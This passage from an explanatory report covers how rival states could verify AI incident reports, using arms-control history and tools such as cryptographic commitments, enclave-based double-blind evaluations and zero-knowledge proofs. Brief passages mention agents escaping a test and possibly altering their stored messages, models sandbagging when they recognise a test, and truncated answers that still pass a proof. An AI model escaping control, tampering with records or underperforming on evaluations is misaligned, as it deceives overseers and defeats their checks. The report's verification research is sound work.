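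In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia's declaration that year admitted past offensive work, though Western governments thought the account incomplete. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

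Outsiders learned the truth from an insider, from visits and from the pattern of deaths, with little help from the returns. An AI laboratory's engineers could likewise reveal that a notice was false, but the receiving state couldn't count on one of them coming forward in time. The Convention still has no way of checking returns. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that it had no formal verification in August 2026, when negotiators were trying to finish four years of talks on strengthening it.

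### Trust in the government behind the report

A state could believe every line of a rival's notice and still think the rival means it harm. To change that belief, the rival has to do something a hostile state would be unwilling to do.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea into a theory of reassurance. A state can earn trust by taking a risk to cooperate that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. Kydd applied the theory to Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up so many soldiers.

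Suppose the releasing state offers to suspend a military hacking programme. It would lose 6 points by doing so, and there is an 80% chance that its rival responds by cooperating. A state that wants cooperation values it at 10 points, so its expected gain is 8 and it makes the offer. A state that plans to exploit its rival's goodwill values that cooperation at only 5 points, so its expected gain is 4 and it makes no offer. If the loss were 2 points, both kinds of state would make the offer and the rival would learn nothing, and if it were 9, neither would make it. The offer therefore helps the rival tell the two kinds of state apart only if the loss is between 4 and 8 points.

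Real governments are less predictable, so suppose a trustworthy one would make the offer 70% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10% of the time. If the receiving state started with 30% trust in its rival, as in this report's first example, the offer would raise that trust to 75%, whereas finding the agents' addresses in its logs raised it only to 39%.

Some experimental evidence supports the theory. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory to see whether well-meaning players could reassure each other, since some scholars argue that states must always assume the worst about a rival. The signals changed behaviour in the directions the model predicts. But laboratory players know the rules and the payoffs, while governments have to guess what their rival stands to gain.

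That guess is especially important for AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers tend to see AI as a "winner-takes-all race". Suppose they are right, and a state that exploits its rival's goodwill would gain 15 points instead of 5. It could then expect to gain 12 points by making the offer, while a trustworthy state could expect only 8. Any signal that took away enough points to deter the exploiter would also deter the trustworthy state, so such signals could no longer separate them.

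The receiving state may also see openness as manipulation, much as Sullivan thought Beijing saw a trap in American proposals to limit a technology. Suppose Chinese officials think a manipulative American government would make the offer 60% of the time, instead of 10%, because it would expect to gain from looking generous. The same offer would then raise their trust only from 30% to 33%, even though the United States would have given up just as much to make it.

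Proposals for new reports can arouse the same suspicion. Russia wants the biological weapons forms to cover military laboratories that countries run on foreign territory. A government with such laboratories could see this as a demand for transparency or as an attempt to accuse it of wrongdoing, and the proposal might be both.

The releasing state can reduce this problem by asking for nothing when it sends a notice. If the notice came with a request for the ministry's logs, the receiving state would reasonably suspect its rival of using the accident to learn about its networks. A rival could also hide malicious code in the patch, so the hospital group should download it from the software's maker. Its administrators can then act on the warning without having to trust the government that sent it.

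## How can a report be checked without exposing what it protects?

The receiving state in the invented case still can't check the claims that depend on the laboratory's own records. Weapons inspectors have a similar problem, since the surest way to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead is to study its secret design. Arms controllers have worked out ways to check such claims while keeping the object hidden, and computer scientists are now trying to do the same with data.

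### Covered equipment and sealed boxes

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site while the host keeps sensitive items out of view. When one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demands an inspection of another at short notice, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

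Covering equipment during an inspection works well in a chemical plant because chemicals leave traces. Inspectors can sample the floor beside a covered tank and test for nerve agent. In an AI laboratory, they could count the servers, but nothing on the outside of a server shows what its chips are computing.

An information barrier lets inspectors use a measurement they aren't allowed to see. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a detector can identify it in a warhead inside a closed container, but the full measurement could also reveal something about the warhead's design. The detector therefore sends its data to a computer in a shielded box, and the computer checks whether the container holds at least an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The box shows a green or red light and then erases the data. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency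 worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

The host worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. To guard against leaks, the host will want to build the box and keep it afterwards, but inspectors trust a box built by the host least.

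Random choice helps here too. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random to use on the warhead, which the host then keeps, and take five others home to dismantle. If they can recognise a rigged box when they take it apart, the host's best plan is to rig only one, which gives it a 10% chance that the inspectors use the rigged box and never find out.

The green light also shows only that the object passed the agreed test. A plain lump of plutonium would pass this test as easily as a warhead, so governments have to choose the test as carefully as they build the box.

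### Committing to a record

The simplest digital tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. A laboratory could commit to a long record in four steps:

1. It adds a random number to each page, so that nobody can guess the text and test the guess.
2. It puts each page through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if one letter changes.
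3. It combines these strings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single string stands for the whole record, and sends that string to the rival.
4. To reveal one page later, it hands over the page, its random number and a few of the intermediate strings. The rival recalculates the final string and compares it with the one it received.

If the strings match, the laboratory hasn't changed the page since it made the commitment. This method takes almost no computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a trial with Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Committing to everything the model calculated during a run took 5.8 milliseconds. To inspect the calculations along a path through the model, the checker received 3.4 megabytes of data and verified it in about 12 milliseconds. But that data includes some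 of the model's weights, so a rival that ran many such checks would gradually collect the model.

Suppose a state commits to a 200-page record of tests on a new model and publishes a one-page summary. A review panel may open 20 pages of the record. To choose them randomly, each government commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which pages the panel opens. Neither government can steer the choice, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.

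If ten of the 200 pages are false, the chance that the panel opens none of them is (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191), or about 34%, so it has about a 66% chance of opening at least one.

| Pages opened | Chance of opening at least one of ten false pages | Chance of opening a single false page |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 40 | 90% | 20% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

A dishonest state would have little reason to falsify ten pages if the summary depended on only one. The panel should therefore always open the pages that support the summary's main claims and choose the rest at random. It also has to be able to recognise a false page, because a commitment to one is still valid. If the panel recognises false pages only half the time, its chance of catching at least one falls from 66% to about 40%. It could recognise more of them by comparing each page with the original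 logs or repeating the test.

Letting the panel read more of the report won't make up for tests that the laboratory never ran. If nobody checked whether the model could break into a commercial service, even 200 accurate pages wouldn't show whether it could. The two governments could deal with this by agreeing on a list of tests beforehand, so that the panel could see which were missing.

The laboratory could also leave records out, for example by running a test five times and committing only to the best run. This is harder if its computers commit to every record automatically as they create it, before anyone knows which results will be embarrassing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered their stored messages. Automatic hourly commitments, kept where the agents couldn't reach them, would have exposed any later change.

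Finally, the laboratory might have tested one model and deployed another. It can commit to the weights of the model it tested, but somebody still has to confirm that the deployed model has the same weights, without seeing them.

### Testing a hidden model

Some chips can run a program in a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so people elsewhere can check that it's the software they agreed to. Like an information barrier, an enclave can run a test on something secret and release only the result.

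In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw their questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI verification. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

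1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software. It can switch the computer off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party checks the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs it only after both approve.
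5. The enclave releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed should get them.

AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The evaluators had good reason to hide the questions, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, and a question about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

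An earlier trial in 2024, with Britain's testing institute and Anthropic, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset, so it had no real secrets to protect. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the earlier one was useful mainly for showing which features were missing.

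Encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%, a figure Trask and colleagues take from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. But the pilot used a single H100 chip, and the largest models need many computers working together. The team's next step is to use linked groups of enclaves, so nobody has yet shown this method working on the most capable models.

The pilot also had a gap that would matter more between rivals. Developers may want to hide parts of their code as well as the model. The enclave can allow this by restricting hidden code to a list of basic operations that can't send data out. Google's model depended on so much proprietary software that the engineers couldn't apply the restriction to all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted.

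An enclave's protection also depends on the chipmaker and the computer's owner not colluding against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the computers, the model under test and the service that checked the chip's signature. An evaluator that already partly trusts Google could reasonably accept this. A Chinese government institute would have to trust Google, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies. An American institute would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement with Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

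In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) writes that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers didn't build them to resist a determined attack by the United States or China. He suggests adding a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. A laboratory would do its normal work at home, on hardware that automatically makes commitments. It would later take the data to the neutral centre, where computers would check it against the commitments and run the other side's tests. Each government would learn only the result. If the centre were as secure as he hopes, this would greatly ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

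In the invented case, the two governments could use such a centre to search the laboratory's logs. The receiving state would supply a secret list of the ministry's internal addresses, the laboratory would supply its full logs, and a program would report whether any address appeared in them. This could be done without revealing the layout of the ministry's network or how the laboratory's agents reason. A "no" would be much stronger evidence than the notice's statement that the laboratory had found no sign of entry after searching between a quarter and a half of its logs. It would still cover only the logs the laboratory had handed over.

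Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the receiving state may ask thousands of questions. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that combined two sites' statistics in an enclave, hid any result below five and added small random errors to the rest. An answer with random errors would be useless to a hospital that wants to know whether agents got into its machines, so for incidents governments would do better to limit the number of questions.

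### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for inspecting nuclear warheads. Inspectors have one warhead that they accept as genuine and another object that the host claims is identical. They fire neutrons through each, and a set of detectors counts those that get through.

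Suppose 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead to a particular detector. The host secretly starts that detector's count at 700, so that it finishes at 1,000, and sets the others to finish at the same total. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the design, but if it is a fake, some of the totals will differ from 1,000.

The host could try to cheat by preparing a special set of detectors for a fake. The inspectors guard against this by choosing at random, after the host has prepared both sets, which set to use with which object. A host that cheats then has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about one chance in a thousand over ten rounds.

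For AI, the developer first commits to a model's weights, then runs the model on a prompt and computes a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't require trust in a chipmaker, but computing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a new system and compares it with others. The table gives figures for three systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which compares zkLLM with the paper's own method. The developers of Sable and FlashProve measured their own systems, on different hardware.

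| System | Model tested | Time to compute the proof | Size of the proof | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026), from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token | About 220 seconds for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |

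Computing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proofs for the almost four billion tokens that 300 agents might produce in three days would cost about $60,000. That would be affordable, but the estimate assumes a model no bigger than Qwen2.5-32B working on short passages. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters, and some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were millions of tokens long.

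Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, so Sable isn't a true zero-knowledge system. Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg, a competitor, says it normally checks only one token in each passage and accepts a shortened reply as complete. A laboratory could therefore cut off an answer before the alarming part and still produce a valid proof.

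Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines, so both new systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted model chose the same next token as the original in only 86% of cases. The proof therefore describes the model people use only if the developer deploys the converted version.

Researchers are also developing proofs about training that could help a state show how it built a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time for a 512-token sample of 15.7 seconds for its smallest model, with 0.125 billion parameters, and 130.6 seconds for its largest, with 13 billion. Proving time grew much more slowly than model size, but frontier models train on trillions of tokens.

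No proof can show that a test was a good one. A model may also hold back its abilities when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The proof would then correctly show that the committed model gave a weak answer, but the rival would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability to do better.

### How soon could governments use these tools?

In July 2025 a large group led from Oxford University assessed which international AI agreements governments could verify (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). The group made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that treaties would have to cover secret military work.

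| Agreement | Could governments verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

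A voluntary warning about an incident belongs in the top row. A promise to detect and report every escaped agent is closer to the emergency row, the least certain of the items Oxford thought might become workable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from the same month (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), described six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two on devices outside the chips that record network traffic or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

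Both reports say verification could eventually work, but they differ over which parts are ready. Oxford thinks governments could quickly start using the security features that some chips already have. It estimates that devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues give no such timetable. They expect that a determined state could get round both kinds of technology until researchers solve a long list of problems.

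The two papers also disagree about how far verification can rely on people. The RAND paper describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as the methods most ready to use. It argues that a full version of any of the six methods could verify compliance by itself, but acknowledges that nobody knows how well the ones that rely on people would work. The Oxford paper argues that people are too unreliable and too great a security risk for an agreement to depend on them alone. The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some support to both views, because a defector exposed it, but only after years of deception.

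Building institutions could take longer than building devices. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency that would eventually inspect data centres, and thought that creating such institutions might take "years or decades". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the need for substantial political will among the main barriers. Oxford's five-year estimate starts only when governments make a serious effort, so it is compatible with a much later date.

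Where the Oxford and RAND reports agree, they aren't two fully independent opinions, because Miles Brundage contributed to both. He also contributed to the report on Google's pilot. Both the Oxford and RAND reports concentrate on large-scale computing. RAND's covers thousands of chips used for several months, so its methods could miss a short test like the one in the invented case, even though several hundred agents escaped from it.

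### Building the tools together

If one government supplied the checking device, the other would suspect a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets its maker read secrets or fake a result. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification research among the safer areas for rivals to share, and argue that both sides would be more willing to rely on tools they built together. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped the two countries agree on methods for checking limits on nuclear tests.

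The Open Skies Treaty dealt with the same suspicion by dividing control of the equipment. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply the aircraft itself. In a neutral data centre, one government might similarly supply the computers and the other the testing program, with each inspecting the other's part.

Software is the easier part to inspect. If its developers publish the source code and exact build instructions, each government can build its own copy and compare its fingerprint with the one the enclave reports. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest builder who gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution. In Google's pilot, outsiders couldn't check every layer this way, because building part of the operating system required Google's private keys.

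A backdoor in published code could still look like an ordinary mistake. Rewards for finding flaws would help, but an intelligence agency might pay more for the same flaw and keep it secret.

Chips are much harder to check because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could dismantle some chips and use others from the same batch, as with the ten boxes, but they would have to find one altered circuit among billions. The group therefore prefers separate checking devices made with older, simpler technology, which the two countries could manufacture together. These devices could be slow, since they would only record or check what the AI chips did.

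Joint work can itself expose secrets. Engineers may need to know a good deal about a rival's AI hardware to design a device that attaches to it, so Bucknall and colleagues see an advantage in devices that work with any chip. Tests can also expose secrets, because a government that keeps its questions hidden to stop the other side from training for them could include some that draw out information about how the model works. The neutral centre can limit this risk by releasing only a score, provided that both governments have approved the program that calculates it.

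The Oxford group also suggests running two verification systems side by side on different hardware. If each government built one and both governments accepted a result only when the systems agreed, a state could fake compliance only by corrupting its rival's system as well as its own. But the state under inspection would then have its rival's device next to its secrets, so the arrangement protects better against cheating than against spying.

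## How much transparency can two rivals bear?

Even a carefully designed check can show a rival something it could use in a war or an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a model of when states will accept that risk.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete, because states could let their rivals inspect them, and cheating isn't worth trying if the rival would see it at once. They therefore asked why states so often refuse inspections.

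### The model

Two states repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. The "builder" could develop new weapons, and the "watcher" wants to know whether it is doing so. Each period has four steps:

1. The watcher either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers the builder a share of whatever is in dispute.
2. The builder chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also starts a conflict.
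3. If it accepted, the builder decides whether to spend money on trying to build the weapons.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out, because the builder wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, the watcher may still detect it, and has a better chance if the builder is open.

"Conflict" here means any costly response, including invasion, sabotage, sanctions or an arms race. Openness can help the inspecting state in all of these, since its inspectors may recruit spies, pick targets or notice weaknesses.

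Without a deal, the builder tries to arm. It stays closed because openness would put it at a disadvantage in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the watcher already expects.

Under a deal, the builder promises not to arm, and the watcher gives it a larger share in return. Coe and Vaynman show that the deal must meet two requirements. The watcher must be likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement), and it must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal (the security requirement).

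### When the builder can stay closed

If the builder stays closed, the watcher has to rely on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth, compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one period of building succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that the watcher detects an attempt that failed | To be calculated |
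| S | The surplus, or what the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| k | The cost of one period of building | 0.2 |
| W | What the builder could expect from a conflict once it had the weapons | W − V = 5 |
| V | What the builder gets if the deal collapses | |

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where the builder gives up k now for a chance of gaining W − V next period. The left side is the reward it stands to lose. The watcher can offer at most the whole surplus, and the builder loses this reward if its attempt succeeds or if the watcher detects a failed attempt.

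With these values, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.275. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.095 + 0.855τ. The two are equal when τ is 0.18/0.855, so the watcher must have about a 21% chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

Detection at that rate is far from certain. A builder that kept trying would get its weapons before the watcher caught it about 35% of the time, but on average it would gain nothing by trying. The detection rate the watcher needs is sensitive to how fast the builder can work. If each period of building had a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the watcher would need a 74% chance of detection.

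Coe and Vaynman expect large warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are big and look different from civilian ships. They also point out that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less if the country already had a hundred.

### When openness wrecks the deal

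Suppose the watcher's own spies and satellites detect only 15% of attempts. A closed deal would fail, so the builder would have to open up. An open deal must pass a similar detection test, using the higher detection rate and the states' prospects in a conflict while the builder is open. It must also satisfy a second condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

X is what the watcher could expect to get from starting a conflict while the builder was open. The right side is everything the two states have to share, 20 points in the example. The left side is the value of the current period, 1 point, plus what each state could get by breaking the deal. The watcher could break it by using what it had learned to attack, and the builder could break it by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left side is larger, no division of the 20 points will keep both states in the deal.

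In the example, the builder and the watcher have a surplus of 1 point to divide. Expelling the inspectors and arming would give the builder a 10% chance of winning 5 points, which is worth about 0.29 points after subtracting the cost of building. The deal must give the builder at least that much, which leaves at most 0.71 points for the watcher. If openness improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict by more than 0.71 points, the deal fails.

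The table applies both tests to four invented levels of openness. It assumes that the builder loses whatever the watcher gains.

| What the builder shows | Chance of detection | Watcher's gain in a conflict | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0 | 21% | Fails: too little detection |
| A short summary | 20% | 0.1 | 22% | Fails: too little detection |
| A filtered report, with some checks | 28% | 0.3 | 24% | Works |
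| Everything inspectors ask for | 40% | 0.8 | 30% | Fails: the watcher learns too much |

With more openness, the better-informed watcher can demand more of the surplus. The builder then has less to lose by cheating, so more detection is needed to deter it. Full inspection provides more than enough detection, but the deal still fails because the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping to the deal.

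Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn whether the builder was arming and nothing else. This result depends on their assumption that each period in the model is too short for the builder to finish its weapons before the watcher responds.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that the watcher never gets false alarms. Frequent false alarms would make a deal harder, because an honest builder might be punished anyway. In the appendix, they let both states build and watch, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. A deal then fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

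### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to find and end its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a closed deal was impossible because the United States couldn't watch Iraq well enough from outside. Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid how close it was to a nuclear weapon. It then concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They had little direct evidence and thought Iraq was good at hiding it.

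Inspectors could have settled the question, but their access would have endangered Saddam because the United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

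In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections raised this concern. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own safety.

Coe and Vaynman reject the conventional explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, because the political scientist Gregory Koblentz found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost when it searched the country after the invasion. That shows a thorough search was possible, but by then there was no regime left for it to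 endanger.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is harder to accept because it assumes that disarmament would have satisfied the United States. The covert campaign suggests that some officials wanted Saddam removed from power, and clean inspection reports might not have changed their minds.

### Ships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

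The great powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but never reached similar agreements on armies or air forces. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies couldn't detect small violations of the tonnage limits, but the Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

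Aircraft and armies were much harder to watch. A factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections might have worked, since the Allies had used them to enforce the limits on Germany after the First World War. France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

British cabinet papers show why ministers feared arms inspections. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack. If inspectors revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister called it, ministers feared France would see that the promise was worth little. Britain was therefore hiding its weakness from a friendly country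 as well as from possible enemies. The United States worried about Japan learning too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman say they found little support for this in the conference records and internal papers they examined. Negotiators discussed the distinction, but each country tended to claim that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

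This is probably the best of the three cases for the theory, because the same governments, in the same period, accepted the limits they could monitor and rejected the others. The naval limits held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon the limits.

### The Cold War

In 1951 the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting what inspectors could see.

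In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately had doubts about letting Soviet inspectors into American factories. In other negotiations, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it wouldn't have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to say no.

The two countries did agree to limit missile launchers in 1972, in the SALT I treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, which could count silos and submarines without inspections. The treaty limited launchers because satellites couldn't reliably count the missiles themselves. But the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By the 1970s the two sides were closer to parity, so better satellites may not fully explain the agreement.

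The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did include inspections. It banned a class of land-based missiles, some on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape satellites. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive sites in the United States, and even factories unrelated to missiles. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, after a breakfast cereal whose factory would have been open to inspection.

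Negotiators settled on continuous monitoring of one production site in each country and shorter inspections elsewhere. Both would end after a set period. The Soviet site made the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could tell them apart by the size of the second stage without revealing much else about the SS-25. The Soviet Union might still have been able to hide some violations, but the Americans judged that they would detect enough of them.

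Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a 1986 Politburo meeting about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political members outvoted him. They had come to think inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken it.

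Some historians blame domestic politics for the failure of other negotiations, since hawks could block agreements that they thought would let the rival cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that governments could have satisfied the hawks with more thorough inspections if those inspections hadn't been dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev may also have wanted a treaty for other reasons, which would have given him a motive to decide that inspections were safe. The theory depends on how severe officials thought the trade-off was, and what they said about it may have reflected a decision they had already made. The X-ray device is stronger evidence, because it reduced what inspectors could learn regardless of what politicians thought.

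Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how many other military and civilian activities use the same technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals a lot about those other activities when the technology is widely used.

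They studied 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed so much over time that they count as more than one.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| They are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

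Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Their main example is the failure of three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 on weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but had no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then armed forces and businesses also relied on satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about these satellites.

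Nuclear technology is just as hard to classify from outside, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors at such a plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they didn't mention any danger to their wider defences. They also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

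Vaynman and Volpe offer a different explanation for SALT I. American analysts reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme and Soviet missile forces used the same rockets and launch sites. By 1971 analysts could tell the two apart because the Soviet Union had put its missiles in silos and was launching larger rockets into space from known sites. This change made missiles easier to limit even without better satellites. But satellites were improving at the same time, so we can't tell from the treaty alone which change mattered more.

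### Political upheaval as an opportunity

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that rivals are more likely to risk an arms control agreement when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest, makes the other less sure what to expect from it. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, using a broad definition that includes peace terms imposed on defeated countries.

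Countries that had trusted each other informally may "hedge" by writing down their promises and exchanging basic reports, while those that had expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with close monitoring.

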